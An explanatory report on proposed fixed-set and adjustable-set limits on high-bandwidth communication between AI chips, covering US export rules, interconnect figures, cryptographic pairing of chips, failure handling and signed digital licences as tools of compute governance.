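# Fixed-set and adjustable-set limits on high-bandwidth communication between AI chips

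## Why limit the links between AI chips?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor that does the arithmetic for AI models. The best-known kinds are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units. No single chip can train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day), so developers join thousands of chips into a cluster, where they constantly exchange data. Some researchers, and the US agency that runs export controls, have therefore looked at limiting which chips may exchange data at high speed. A buyer could still use chips limited in this way for many jobs but would find it hard to train a frontier model on them.

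Suppose two companies each buy 2,048 identical chips. The first can connect all of them and train one large model. The second company's chips come in eight groups of 256. Chips within a group communicate at full speed, but data moves very slowly between a group and anything outside it. The second company has as much computing power as the first, and can run eight medium-sized jobs at once or serve existing models to many users. But it cannot easily combine the eight groups for a single training run.

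Such a group is called a set (or a "pod" in many sources), and the trickle is its outside bandwidth. In a fixed set, the manufacturer permanently fixes the membership when it makes or assembles the chips. In an adjustable set, a digital licence can change the members, their number or their bandwidth. A digital licence is a signed file that a chip checks before it allows a function. It is unrelated to an export licence, which is a government permit to send goods abroad. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes both designs.

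Limits on the links between AI chips are proposed largely because export controls are blunt. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, exporters and officials cannot reliably find out who holds an AI chip after its sale or what they use it for. The controls therefore apply to harmless and worrying buyers alike. The paper calls limits on how many chips can communicate at high speed "bandwidth bottlenecking". Such limits would aim to keep untrusted buyers from developing advanced dual-use AI (AI with both civilian and military uses) while still allowing them other high-end computing.

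The case for limiting links between AI chips depends on frontier training needing high-bandwidth connections. O'Gara and colleagues call these connections essential with current techniques, and they put a typical frontier cluster at more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. If developers learn to train well over slow links, the limit will become much less effective.

### The links inside a data centre

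Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link carries each second. Chipmakers usually quote it in gigabytes or terabytes per second (GB/s or TB/s), while makers of network equipment usually use gigabits or terabits per second (Gb/s or Tb/s). A byte has eight bits, so 1.6 Tb/s equals 200 GB/s.

A server commonly holds four or eight AI chips, and a rack is a cabinet of servers. The fastest links connect chips within a server or a rack. NVIDIA's version is NVLink. In NVIDIA's Rubin generation of 2026, NVLink switches, which pass data from any port to any other, let each of the 72 GPUs in a rack reach every other at full speed. Data leaving the rack passes through a network card and then a second kind of switch, which uses a general networking standard such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. A separate connection, PCIe, joins a chip to other devices in its server.

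The table gives figures for the Rubin generation. The NVLink and PCIe figures come from NVIDIA, which marks its NVLink specifications as preliminary. The network card figure comes from NVIDIA's technical account of the platform, and the Ethernet switch figure comes from the trade site Hashrate Index.

| Link | What it joins | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 | A GPU and the 71 others in its rack | 3.6 TB/s per GPU, both directions together |
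| PCIe Gen6 | A chip and other devices in its server | About 0.25 TB/s, both directions together |
| ConnectX-9 network card | A GPU and the network between racks | 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, or 0.2 TB/s each way |
| Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch | Network cards in different racks | 102.4 Tb/s over all ports |

The NVLink figure adds the two directions together, so a GPU can send data to a neighbour in its rack at 1.8 TB/s, about nine times the 0.2 TB/s at which it can send data to a chip in another rack. One Ethernet switch can handle 64 network connections at 1.6 Tb/s each, so a large cluster needs several layers of switches.

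These speeds go out of date quickly. NVLink went from 900 GB/s per GPU in the Hopper generation to 1,800 in Blackwell and 3,600 in Rubin. The network card's speed also doubled, from the 800 Gb/s that StorageReview lists for the preceding system to 1,600 Gb/s.

### What the chips send one another

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing many adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns its input into a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The last layer predicts the next token. During training, software compares this prediction with the real text and works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for each parameter, a number that gives how much to change the parameter and in which direction. The software then adjusts the parameters and begins the next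 step.

Developers divide this work among chips in several ways, usually at the same time. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. The groups must combine their gradients before each adjustment, or the copies would diverge. Every parameter has its own gradient, so the traffic grows with the number of parameters. With 100 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient, each group must share 200 GB of gradients at every step.

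Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers of a model to successive groups of chips. Each group passes activations to the next, and in training the matching gradients travel back along the same path. The volume of this traffic depends on how much text is being processed and how wide the layers are, not directly on the total number of parameters.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer, so chips must repeatedly combine partial results before any of them can continue. Developers try to keep this traffic on their fastest links. Many recent models also contain "experts", alternative blocks of parameters, only a few of which process each token. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips, which send each token's activations to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. Engineers call this all-to-all communication because any chip may need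 to exchange data with any other.

Inference, the running of a finished model, involves no gradients, but a big model still spans many chips, and activations still cross the links between them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek serves its models with one unit of 32 GPUs to process prompts and another of 144 to generate answers. The first unit has to send its stored intermediate results to the second, so a fast version of this service would need both in one set of at least 176 chips. User traffic is much smaller, because it consists of tokens of a few bytes each. A limit on outside bandwidth relies on this difference, since a link far too slow for the gradients of a large model can carry a very large number of conversations.

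### The export rules of 2022 and 2023

The United States first tried a simpler approach in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, published a rule requiring an export licence for certain chips bound for China. A chip fell under this control only if it had both a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s and a processing score of at least 4,800. The transfer rate counted both directions and every input and output except those to volatile memory, the chip's working memory. The processing score is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800.

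A manufacturer could therefore leave the processing power alone and slow the links, as NVIDIA did with the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers. The A800 moved data between chips at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The rule also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach the higher rate, which explains why NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. For the next generation, NVIDIA offered the H800, a modified H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind one of DeepSeek's models, gives the H800's NVLink bandwidth as 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s.

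This arrangement lasted about a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that "interconnect bandwidth" would no longer help to decide which chips needed a licence. A chip now needed one if its processing score reached 4,800, or if its score reached 1,600 and its performance density, the score per square millimetre of silicon, reached 5.92. The density test also stopped buyers from getting round the rule by assembling a larger number of smaller chips. NVIDIA expected the new rule to affect products including the A800 and H800, according to a company filing reported by Fortune (2023).

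The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reason in the rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Officials had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the chips that were.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a later example, a training cluster of 2,048 H800s. NVLink connected the eight GPUs in each server, and InfiniBand connected the servers. DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages, spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and also used data parallelism. It avoided tensor parallelism, which would have used the slowed links most heavily. Each server also had eight 400 Gb/s network cards, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes as compensation for the reduced NVLink bandwidth.

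This evidence comes from one company with very capable engineers, who had to write their own communication software and design the model around the hardware. The slower links hindered them, but 2,048 chips still worked as one cluster, and the 2022 threshold would not have stopped the company from connecting more.

### Capping a chip's bandwidth or restricting its partners

The H800 shows the weakness of capping each chip's total bandwidth. Such a cap applies regardless of which device the chip is connected to, and it does not limit the number of chips. A buyer can try to make up for the lost speed per chip with better software or a larger cluster.

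A much lower cap would not fix this neatly either. A cap tight enough to cripple a cluster of 100,000 chips would also cripple a lone server at a university, because eight chips that share a layer by tensor parallelism exchange the same amount of data in both.

In principle, restricting which chips can communicate at high bandwidth avoids that problem. Chips keep their full speed within the set, so small jobs run as before, and the restriction affects only jobs too large for the set.

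The same 2023 rule that dropped the bandwidth threshold also raised this second possibility. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical solutions that would stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers to train "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which developers build many applications.) Chips with an adequate solution might then be exempt from the control. The agency's example was a product with up to 256 accelerators, together with their ordinary processors and network cards, that could communicate with the outside at no more than 1 GB/s. The agency wanted proposals that would be difficult to circumvent, along with estimates of cost, time to market and demand, but the request placed no obligation on any chipmaker.

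The agency's example would severely limit hardware like DeepSeek's. With one 400 Gb/s card per GPU, 256 H800s can together send 12,800 GB/s into the network. The example would cut that to 1 GB/s and leave the links inside the product unchanged. At 1 GB/s, sending the 200 GB of gradients from the model with 100 billion parameters out of the set would take more than three minutes for each step. The 2022 threshold, by contrast, led NVIDIA to cut the H800's NVLink bandwidth by more than half but left customers free to fit fast network cards.

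The agency's wording also allowed the limit to apply "in at least one of" the two directions, inbound or outbound. Slowing one direction is enough to seriously hinder data parallelism, because each group has to send its own gradients and receive the other groups'.

### How a chip can recognise its partners

A cap on total bandwidth is technically easy to implement, because the manufacturer can provide fewer or slower links. NVIDIA's H100 already counts the data it moves over NVLink and PCIe, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But restricting which devices a chip can communicate with requires identifying those devices, which a count of bytes cannot do. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, each device would therefore prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature.

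Signatures depend on a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

To sign a message, the owner combines it with the private key to produce a short string of data called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this exact message, because changing even one character makes the check fail. Two chips can use this to identify each other. One sends a random number, the other signs it and returns the signature, and the first checks the signature against the public keys on its whitelist, the list of chips with which it will communicate at high bandwidth. The random number must be new each time, or an impostor could record an old reply and send it again.

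The same technique protects a digital licence. The issuer, which could be a chipmaker, a government or several parties together, signs the licence with its private key, and every chip carries the matching public key. A chip's owner can read the licence but cannot alter it or write a new one.

All this fails if an owner can copy a chip's private key or replace the software that does the checking. The root of trust, a small, shielded part of the chip, is meant to prevent both. It holds the private key and checks the firmware, the device's built-in software, before it runs. Ansari points to two open designs that engineers can draw on, OpenTitan and Caliptra.

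A root of trust also makes attestation possible, in which the device signs a statement about its identity, firmware and configuration, and a remote party checks the signature. For a set, the statement might list the member chips and the limit on outside bandwidth. The signature shows which device made the statement, but an attacker who controls the device's hardware and firmware could obtain a valid signature on a false statement.

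Consumers and companies already depend on this kind of protection. CNAS cites Apple's iPhone, which uses hardware security to block unauthorised applications, and Google, which uses a similar method to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Google has good reason to want accurate results from its own machines, but the buyer of a restricted chip may want to falsify such results and can keep the chip on its own premises indefinitely. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these protections are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

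## How does a fixed set work?

The fixed set comes from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. According to a summary by O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, a manufacturer assembles AI chips into one unit and authorises each chip in advance to connect only with the others in that unit. A root of trust protects the connections, and the chips stop working if they detect altered firmware or additional chips.

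Several steps in that summary could be engineered in more than one way, and the choice sometimes determines whether the limit works at all.

### Pairing the chips

Each chip first needs an identity that nobody can copy. The usual method is to burn a private key into fuses, microscopic links on the chip that a manufacturer can set only once. Ansari, drawing on the RAND paper, writes that NVIDIA's H100 already leaves the factory with keys fused into it, checks the signature on its firmware each time it starts, and can attest to its state. A fixed set could reuse all of these features.

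In the example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the set includes ordinary processors and network cards as well as AI chips. A set with 256 AI chips, one network card per chip and one processor for every two chips would contain 640 devices. These might come from several manufacturers, and O'Gara and colleagues list securely identifying such a mixture of devices as an unsolved problem.

The manufacturer cannot write the whitelist when it makes the chips, because nobody yet knows which chips will go into the same set. The natural time to write it is after assembly and testing, once technicians have replaced faulty parts. A machine at the end of the line would read every device's public key, write the complete list into each device, and burn a final fuse that blocks further writing. This machine would need close supervision, because a dishonest operator could add a few hundred extra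 identities to a list, making the set too large from the start.

When the buyer switches the set on, the devices identify each other by exchanging random numbers and signatures. A set of 128 chips has 8,128 possible pairs, but each chip takes part in only 127 exchanges, which take very little computation. The chips at each end of a link check each other. If a buyer runs a cable between two fixed sets, the chips at both ends block the fast link, so defeating the check on one side is not enough.

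A signature shows only which device was on the link at that moment, so someone could move the cable after the check. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all the data that leaves a chip over its links and controlling which chips receive the decryption keys. In a fixed set, two partners could agree on a temporary encryption key during start-up, and a device connected later would receive only data it couldn't decrypt. The H100 has encryption circuits for its PCIe connection, but O'Gara and colleagues expected that the NVLink ports would need their own. Without them, chips could repeat the identity check at random intervals, which is less secure.

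### Running the set

Once the checks succeed, traffic inside the set runs at full speed if the encryption circuits can keep up with the links. This part is easy because NVLink already provides fast communication within a group of chips. Ansari points out that the enforced limit on outside traffic does not yet exist. He gives restrictions built into the chips the lowest of four feasibility grades, "speculative", meaning that nobody has a clear path to building them.

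The limit applies to the set as a whole, but each chip can count only its own traffic. Giving each of 256 chips a fixed share of about 4 MB/s would keep the total to about 1 GB/s, but no chip could use another's unused share. If each chip were instead allowed 1 GB/s, the set could exchange 256 GB/s with the outside, which is 256 times the limit in the Bureau's example. A single gateway could count the total, as long as all traffic between the set and the outside had to pass through it.

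If the manufacturer limited only outgoing data, as the Bureau's wording allows, the buyer could still load models and training data at full speed.

The rule for disabling chips should depend on whether the manufacturer has signed the firmware. If a chip shut down after any firmware change, it could never receive a security fix. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes requiring updates, with a security module that blocks a chip from operating until its firmware is up to date, so that owners cannot keep an old version with a known flaw.

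If firmware reads the whitelist and slows the traffic, whoever signs the firmware can remove the limit with an update, so the set is fixed only as long as they choose. Dedicated circuits would avoid this problem. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the RAND and CNAS proposals, expects a purely hardware mechanism to be harder to defeat but more expensive per chip and harder to update.

In practice, the rule on membership would also have to block added chips but tolerate missing ones. O'Gara and colleagues give the connection of additional chips as an example of a change that should disable the set. If a missing chip disabled it too, one dead chip or loose cable would shut down 127 healthy chips.

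### A list of members or one shared key

The list each chip uses to recognise its partners is small because it holds only a hash of each partner's public key, not the whole key. A hash is a short string computed from the key, and it would be different if the key changed. At 32 bytes per hash, a list of 128 chips takes 4,096 bytes, and a list of 640 devices takes about 20,000.

A list of 4,096 bytes fits easily in ordinary memory but would need 32,768 fuses, because each fuse holds a single bit. The manufacturer could instead keep the list in ordinary memory and burn only its hash, which takes 256 fuses. The root of trust would recompute the hash at each start, and any edit to the list would produce a mismatch with the burned hash.

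Alternatively, the manufacturer can put the same secret number, called a group key, in every chip in the set. To check that a partner belongs to the set, a chip sends it a random number. The partner combines this number with the group key and returns the result. The first chip does the same calculation and checks that the two results match. The key takes up 32 bytes whatever the size of the set, and no chip needs a list of the other members.

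Using a group key instead of a list saves memory but is much less secure. The list can be public because it reveals only which chips belong together, but the group key must stay secret in all 128 chips. An attacker can extract it from whichever chip is easiest to attack, including a broken one that has been discarded. The attacker can then use the key to make any number of programmable devices pass as members, and an investigator cannot tell which chip the key came from.

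When each chip has its own private key, an attacker who extracts one key can impersonate only that chip, not the other 127. But several devices could still use the stolen key at once, each on a link to a different member of the set. The members would have to compare their connections to notice the duplicates.

Rohlf argues that a good mechanism should make the resources needed for an attack grow at least in proportion to the number of chips the attacker wants to free. A software flaw common to every chip fails this test, because an attacker who finds it once can use it on all of them. A key unique to each chip comes much closer to passing, since the attacker may need custom equipment to extract each key. A group key falls in between, because the attacker must extract one key per set. If a manufacturer reused a group key across many sets, one extraction would free them all.

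If someone steals an identity from a fixed set, it stays valid for as long as the set is in use. The owner of an ordinary network can remove a stolen identity from the list or issue a new group key, but neither is possible in a fixed set once the last fuse has blown.

Signed certificates are a compromise. The manufacturer signs a short statement that a particular chip belongs to, say, set 17. Each chip stores its own certificate, its set number and the manufacturer's public key, a few hundred bytes in total, and still has its own private key. The manufacturer can sign another certificate for set 17 at any time, which makes repairs simple but means the set's membership is no longer truly fixed. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could add chips to any set the manufacturer had sold.

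### When a chip fails

Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, which O'Gara and colleagues say may be a particular challenge for fixed sets. Normally a technician replaces the faulty part with a new one. In a fixed set, the new chip is not on any other chip's list, so its neighbours will not communicate with it at high bandwidth.

Meta's training job for Llama 3 405B stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta attributed 58.7% of these stops, about 246, to problems with the GPUs, including their memory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use 128 chips as their example of a set because Meta did most of the training in groups of that size. The job's GPUs would make up 128 such sets, with an average of 1.9 GPU faults per set in the 54 days, or about 13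 a year.

Far fewer than 13 chips a year may need replacing, because many faults disappear after a restart. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times. But the 13 faults exclude those in network cards and processors, which would also belong to the set. The record also covers only one company's H100s under heavy load, so newer chips may fail more or less often.

If one GPU fault in four permanently disables a chip, a set of 128 would lose about three chips a year, or 16 over five years if each were replaced. The table compares four responses, assuming that a trip to the factory takes two weeks.

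| Response | Approximate cost for a set of 128 over five years |
|---|---|
| Carry on with fewer chips | 6% of capacity on average, with 15 chips missing at the end |
| Include spares from the start | 23 extra chips (18% more) for a 95% chance of never running out |
| Return the set after every failure | Six and a half weeks out of service each year, or 12.5% of capacity |
| Return the set once a year | 5% of capacity, counting both the trip and the dead chips waiting for it |

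On these assumptions, replacement would be inconvenient but tolerable for a buyer. If every GPU fault permanently disabled a chip, continuing with fewer chips would reduce capacity by 22% on average, which would be much harder to accept.

Even the 6% figure holds only if software can use all the surviving chips. In older designs, NVLink connects only the eight GPUs of one server, and a job that splits each layer across eight chips needs servers with all eight working. After five years, only about six of the set's 16 servers would still meet that requirement. The buyer would then have to rewrite the job for smaller groups or leave many working chips idle.

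One drawback of spares is that a buyer who receives 151 authorised chips can use all 151 from the start, unless the hardware keeps the spares switched off until another chip in the set fails. A regulator could count the spares towards the permitted size, or the manufacturer could whitelist the spares but keep them in its warehouse, handing one over only in exchange for a failed chip.

Warehousing spares works, but it wastes chips because a spare for one set can't be used in any other. A fleet of 100,000 chips contains about 781 sets of 128, which would need roughly 18,000 dedicated spares over five years. If any spare could go to any set, about 13,000 would be enough.

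The manufacturer also cannot simply mail the buyer a new chip. A loose chip with a blank whitelist could join a cluster of any size, so it would be the kind of chip that export controls are meant to restrict.

Sending whole sets back for repair might also involve paperwork. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) asked the Bureau to confirm that moving an already authorised item within a country for repair needs no new authorisation. That request would not cover a set that has to cross a border to reach its factory.

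O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a manufacturer can securely update a set's membership so that broken hardware can be replaced. A signed update would solve most of the problems above, but it would also turn the fixed set into a limited kind of adjustable set.

### Racks sold as one unit

Chips are increasingly sold in large assembled units, which makes fixed sets somewhat easier to set up. The NVLink switches in a Rubin rack already connect only that rack's 72 GPUs. The assembler already has to test the whole rack, so it could write the whitelists at the end of testing. NVIDIA also advertises rack-wide confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted as it moves between chips. Chipmakers may therefore develop, for commercial reasons, much of the technology needed to identify partner chips and encrypt their traffic.

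A rack also handles failed chips better, because software can form new groups of eight from the GPUs that still work. Forming a group from GPUs in different eight-GPU servers would send the heaviest traffic over the slower network.

Customers build large clusters by joining racks through their network cards, not through the fast links inside each rack. The 72 GPUs in a rack can together send 14.4 TB/s through these cards, and a limit of 1 GB/s would cut this by a factor of 14,400. Without such a limit, a list of the 72 members would not stop a buyer from joining racks into a large cluster.

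Product sizes do not match the Bureau's figure of 256 chips neatly either. Three Rubin racks contain 216 GPUs, the most that fits under that figure without splitting a rack. DeepSeek's service, which needs at least 176 chips in one set, would take all three. The set would have to send data between racks through network cards and switches, which the whitelist would also have to cover. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 exceeds the Bureau's figure in a single product, with 384 chips.

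Repair remains awkward because technicians usually replace a whole tray, which holds several GPUs, one or two processors and their network cards. None of the devices on the new tray would be paired with the rest of a fixed set. One dead GPU could therefore cause the set to lose several healthy members, unless a repair shop replaced only the dead part and returned the same tray. Many racks also come from assembly companies rather than from NVIDIA, so the supervised pairing station would have to operate in several firms' factories.

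### A permanent limit or one added later

CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to secure AI chips well enough for governance mechanisms like the fixed set. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses "fixed set" more loosely, for any measure that caps the bandwidth between chips or the number that can connect. It expects limits built into the chips to take several years of research and require manufacturers' cooperation. Slow cables or physical separation inside a data centre could be introduced much sooner, but they depend on continuing oversight of the building.

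Scher and Thiergart took the idea from the RAND paper and moved the limit out of the chip. They would install special network equipment around sets of chips already in use, with a visible switch between a fast and a slow setting. Inspectors and cameras would check it. Such a limit is easy to reverse, which they see as both an advantage and a weakness. Governments could relax it if large training runs became safe, but a government that changed its mind about a treaty could also abandon it very quickly.

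The limit on a fixed set is permanent. There is no switch that the buyer could use to undo it or that inspectors would have to guard. But the manufacturer has to choose the set's size and outside bandwidth years before the chips wear out. If training methods improve and 1 GB/s turns out to be too high, the manufacturer can lower the limit only on sets it hasn't built yet.

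## How does an adjustable set work?

An adjustable set replaces the permanent list of a fixed set with a signed digital licence that the issuer can change. The chips leave the factory able to join many different sets, and the licence determines which one they belong to for the next week or month. If 1 GB/s of outside bandwidth proves too high, the issuer can lower it in the next licence, even for chips that have been running for years.

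The adjustable set has no settled name. O’Gara and colleagues call it an "adjustable cap". CNAS's working paper includes it under bandwidth bottlenecking, with technical parameters that the exporter could update. CNAS reasons that AI development changes quickly, and a permanent limit would tie policy to one approach for a whole generation of hardware. The paper also gives "fixed set" as another name for bandwidth bottlenecking, which is confusing because the members of a fixed set never change.

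*Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) suggested renewable licences for hardware, which would tie a chip's operation to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews, much like the product licences that unlock software. Intel already sells licences for extra functions on some of its chips, under a scheme called Intel On Demand.

### What a licence can change

A licence could set which chips belong to the set, how many partners each chip may have, the total bandwidth among the members, or the bandwidth to chips outside it. O’Gara and colleagues use "adjustable cap" for more than one of these limits, which have very different effects. They introduce it as a limit on the total number of connected chips or the total bandwidth between them, but their technical account describes a limit on how many chips each chip can communicate with.

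Naming the members is the strictest option. In CNAS's version, every device has an updatable list of approved partners and slows or refuses a connection to any device not on it. The owner must return to the issuer for every change to the list.

A cap on the number of partners a chip may have can be enforced without specifying which chips they are. Each chip checks that the device at the other end has a genuine identity, counts its own partners and refuses any beyond the cap. An owner could replace a failed chip with any other of the same kind without asking anyone.

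A cap on total bandwidth lets the owner choose between fewer chips with faster links and more chips with slower ones. The 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack have about 259 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth in total. A cap at that level would also allow 288 chips at the H100's 900 GB/s, or 648 at the H800's 400 GB/s. In practice, each chip would need a fixed share of the total, as with outside bandwidth.

CNAS also suggests that each device could count the devices on its high-speed network and slow down, shut down or disable features useful for training if the count is too high. This is the number a regulator cares about. But a chip can detect only the devices directly connected to it, so it would have to rely on data from them to count the rest.

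The outside bandwidth can change while the membership stays the same. For example, Scher and Thiergart propose a switch for existing data centres with a slow setting of about 1 Mb/s and a normal setting of 400 Gb/s, which is about 400,000 times faster.

### Chips in a ring

A cap on each chip's partners does not limit the size of the cluster. If each chip may have only two partners, the owner can connect chip 1 to chip 2, chip 2 to chip 3 and so on, then connect the last chip back to chip 1. Every chip in this ring has exactly two partners, however many chips the owner adds.

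A ring also works well for data parallelism. For example, four chips in a ring might have gradients of 3, 5, 2 and 6 for one parameter. Each chip sends its number to the neighbour on its right and adds the number arriving from the left to its own total. In each later round, it passes on the number it has just received and adds the new arrival to its total. After three rounds, all four chips have the total, 16, although no chip has communicated directly with the one opposite.

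Engineers use a more efficient version, which cuts the gradients into as many pieces as there are chips. With N chips, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients. A model with 10 billion parameters has 20 GB of gradients at two bytes per parameter, so each chip sends 39.7 GB in a ring of 128 chips and 40 GB in a ring of 100,000, an increase of less than 1%.

Very long rings add delay. In the ring of 100,000 chips, the pieces pass through about 200,000 successive hand-overs. At five microseconds each, these would add a second to every training step. Four partners per chip would be enough to fix this, because the owner could arrange the chips in a grid of 316 rows and 316 columns and combine gradients along the rows and columns in about 1,260 hand-overs. Google's TPUs already connect in grids, with each chip wired directly to only a few neighbours.

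So a cap of one partner allows only pairs of chips, and any higher cap allows a cluster of any size. Giving each chip its own list of approved partners has the same flaw. Chip 2's list can contain chips 1 and 3 while chip 3's list contains chips 2 and 4, so the owner can build the ring again without violating any list.

The remedy is to give all members the same closed list. Before opening a fast link, two chips check each other's identity and compare hashes of their complete lists, and they refuse the link if the hashes differ. If chip A accepts chip B, and B accepts chip C, then all three must have the same list. The same is true along a chain of any length. Each chip also appears on its own list, so every chip that A can reach over fast links, directly or through others, is on A's list. A list of 128 therefore allows at most 128 connected chips, however the owner arranges the cables. The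 extra check adds only 32 bytes to each exchange.

*Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a procedure that could let the certificate issuer catch the ring instead. The owner first declares every pair of devices that may communicate. A small trusted processor at each chip then requests approval for the chip's partners from the issuer, an outside system, with optional limits on bandwidth or time. The issuer replies with a certificate and the partners' public keys, which the processor uses to set up encrypted links.

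An issuer with the complete map could spot a ring before approving it. But the issuer would have to compare each new request with every approval still in force, or the owner could submit the ring as a series of short, harmless-looking chains. Chips that compare closed lists would not join those chains even if the issuer missed the pattern.

### A sample licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a digital licence that determines whether a single AI chip may run at all. The licence contains the chip's identity, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that time a chip's operations) and a signature. A licence for a set also needs a list of the set's members and the bandwidth limits. The table shows a possible licence for a set of 128 H100s, with 1 GB/s of outside bandwidth divided equally among them.

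| Field | Sample entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Hashes of 128 chips' public keys | Use of the licence on other chips, and rings |
| Bandwidth inside the set | 900 GB/s per chip | Faster links than the issuer approved |
| Outside bandwidth | 7.8 MB/s per chip | Fast links to other sets |
| Serial number | 37 | A second use of the same licence |
| Expiry | 1,000 trillion clock cycles after loading | Indefinite use |
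| Minimum firmware version | 12 | Use of old firmware with a known flaw |
| Signature | 64 bytes from the issuer | Forged or altered licences |

The file is a little over 4 KB, nearly all of it the list, and every member receives the same copy. The allowance is the one in Petrie's example, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under a week.

The owner requests the licence by collecting the chips' identities and sending them to the issuer with the proposed limits. Petrie points out that the request could be sent by email, even for air-gapped chips, which have no connection to outside networks. The issuer looks up the chips in its register, confirms that the owner may use them and that the list is not too long, and signs the file. Who should hold the signing key is both a political and a technical question.

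When the file arrives, each chip's root of trust checks the signature. The check fails if the owner has added a 129th member or raised a bandwidth limit. The chip then looks for its own identity on the list, which stops the owner from copying the licence to other chips. This works only if nobody can change a chip's identity. Otherwise, as Petrie notes, one licence could serve thousands of chips.

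The chip also checks that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted before and that the values are reasonable (for example, that no allowance is negative). If every check passes, it permanently records the serial number, loads the list and the limits, and starts identifying its partners. From then on, it subtracts each clock cycle from the allowance.

All of this depends on a secure update channel. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers might try to broadcast false instructions to raise a cap. They leave open whether caps or whitelists can be adjustable without letting an attacker with moderate resources easily bypass the system.

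### Serial numbers or random numbers

The record of serial numbers has to survive when the chip is switched off, and the owner must not be able to reset it. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could copy its contents before using a licence and restore them afterwards. Petrie suggests fuses, and guesses that existing chips may have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, weekly licences over five years need 260 fuses and daily ones need 1,825. Existing chips might therefore support weekly renewal, but probably not daily.

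A shared licence can use up many fuses at once. If chips from a set that has reached licence number 37 join others that have reached 52, the new licence must be number 53 or higher, so the first group uses up at least 16 fuses. Numbering licences by the week would keep the numbers aligned across all sets.

A nonce, a random number that a device uses only once, removes the need for a permanent record. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that generates a nonce, which the owner passes to the issuer. The issuer returns a signed licence that is valid only for that nonce. The chip rejects an old licence because it contains an old nonce. Petrie estimates that a new 128-bit nonce has about a 1 in 10 trillion trillion chance of matching one from any of 36 trillion earlier licences.

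The 2025 design also repeats the check in thousands of small "security blocks" scattered among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each block has its own nonce and allowance, and controls some essential function. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. With 1,000 blocks per chip, a set of 128 chips would send 128,000 nonces at each renewal, or about 2 MB.

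These blocks control whether a chip works, not which chips it communicates with. But Petrie's examples of essential functions include a circuit that directs packets of data around the chip. A designer could put similar blocks in the circuits that serve the fast links. A chip without a valid licence would then lose those links but could still calculate.

For a set, the nonces could go into the shared file beside the members' identities, adding about 2 KB at one nonce per chip. However, each chip must contact the issuer again after losing power. At the Llama 3 fault rate, a set of 128 would have about 13 GPU faults a year, so it might need an unscheduled licence about once a month. Restarts for other reasons would add to this. If the chips compared only the lists of identities, a new nonce for one chip would not affect the comparison, and the other members could keep working.

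Nonces also make it harder to save up licences. An owner who expects the issuer to become stricter might request generous licences now and load them later. In 2024, Petrie proposed that the issuer grant more licences only after attestation that the chips had used their earlier ones. With nonces, the chip could instead discard any request that went unanswered for, say, an hour.

### How often to renew

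O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap that chips check periodically, restricting their communication if the issuer has lowered it. An owner who dislikes the new cap could block the message. Petrie sees the same problem with switching chips off remotely, because no signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection. The chip therefore has to fall back to the low limit by itself unless a new licence arrives.

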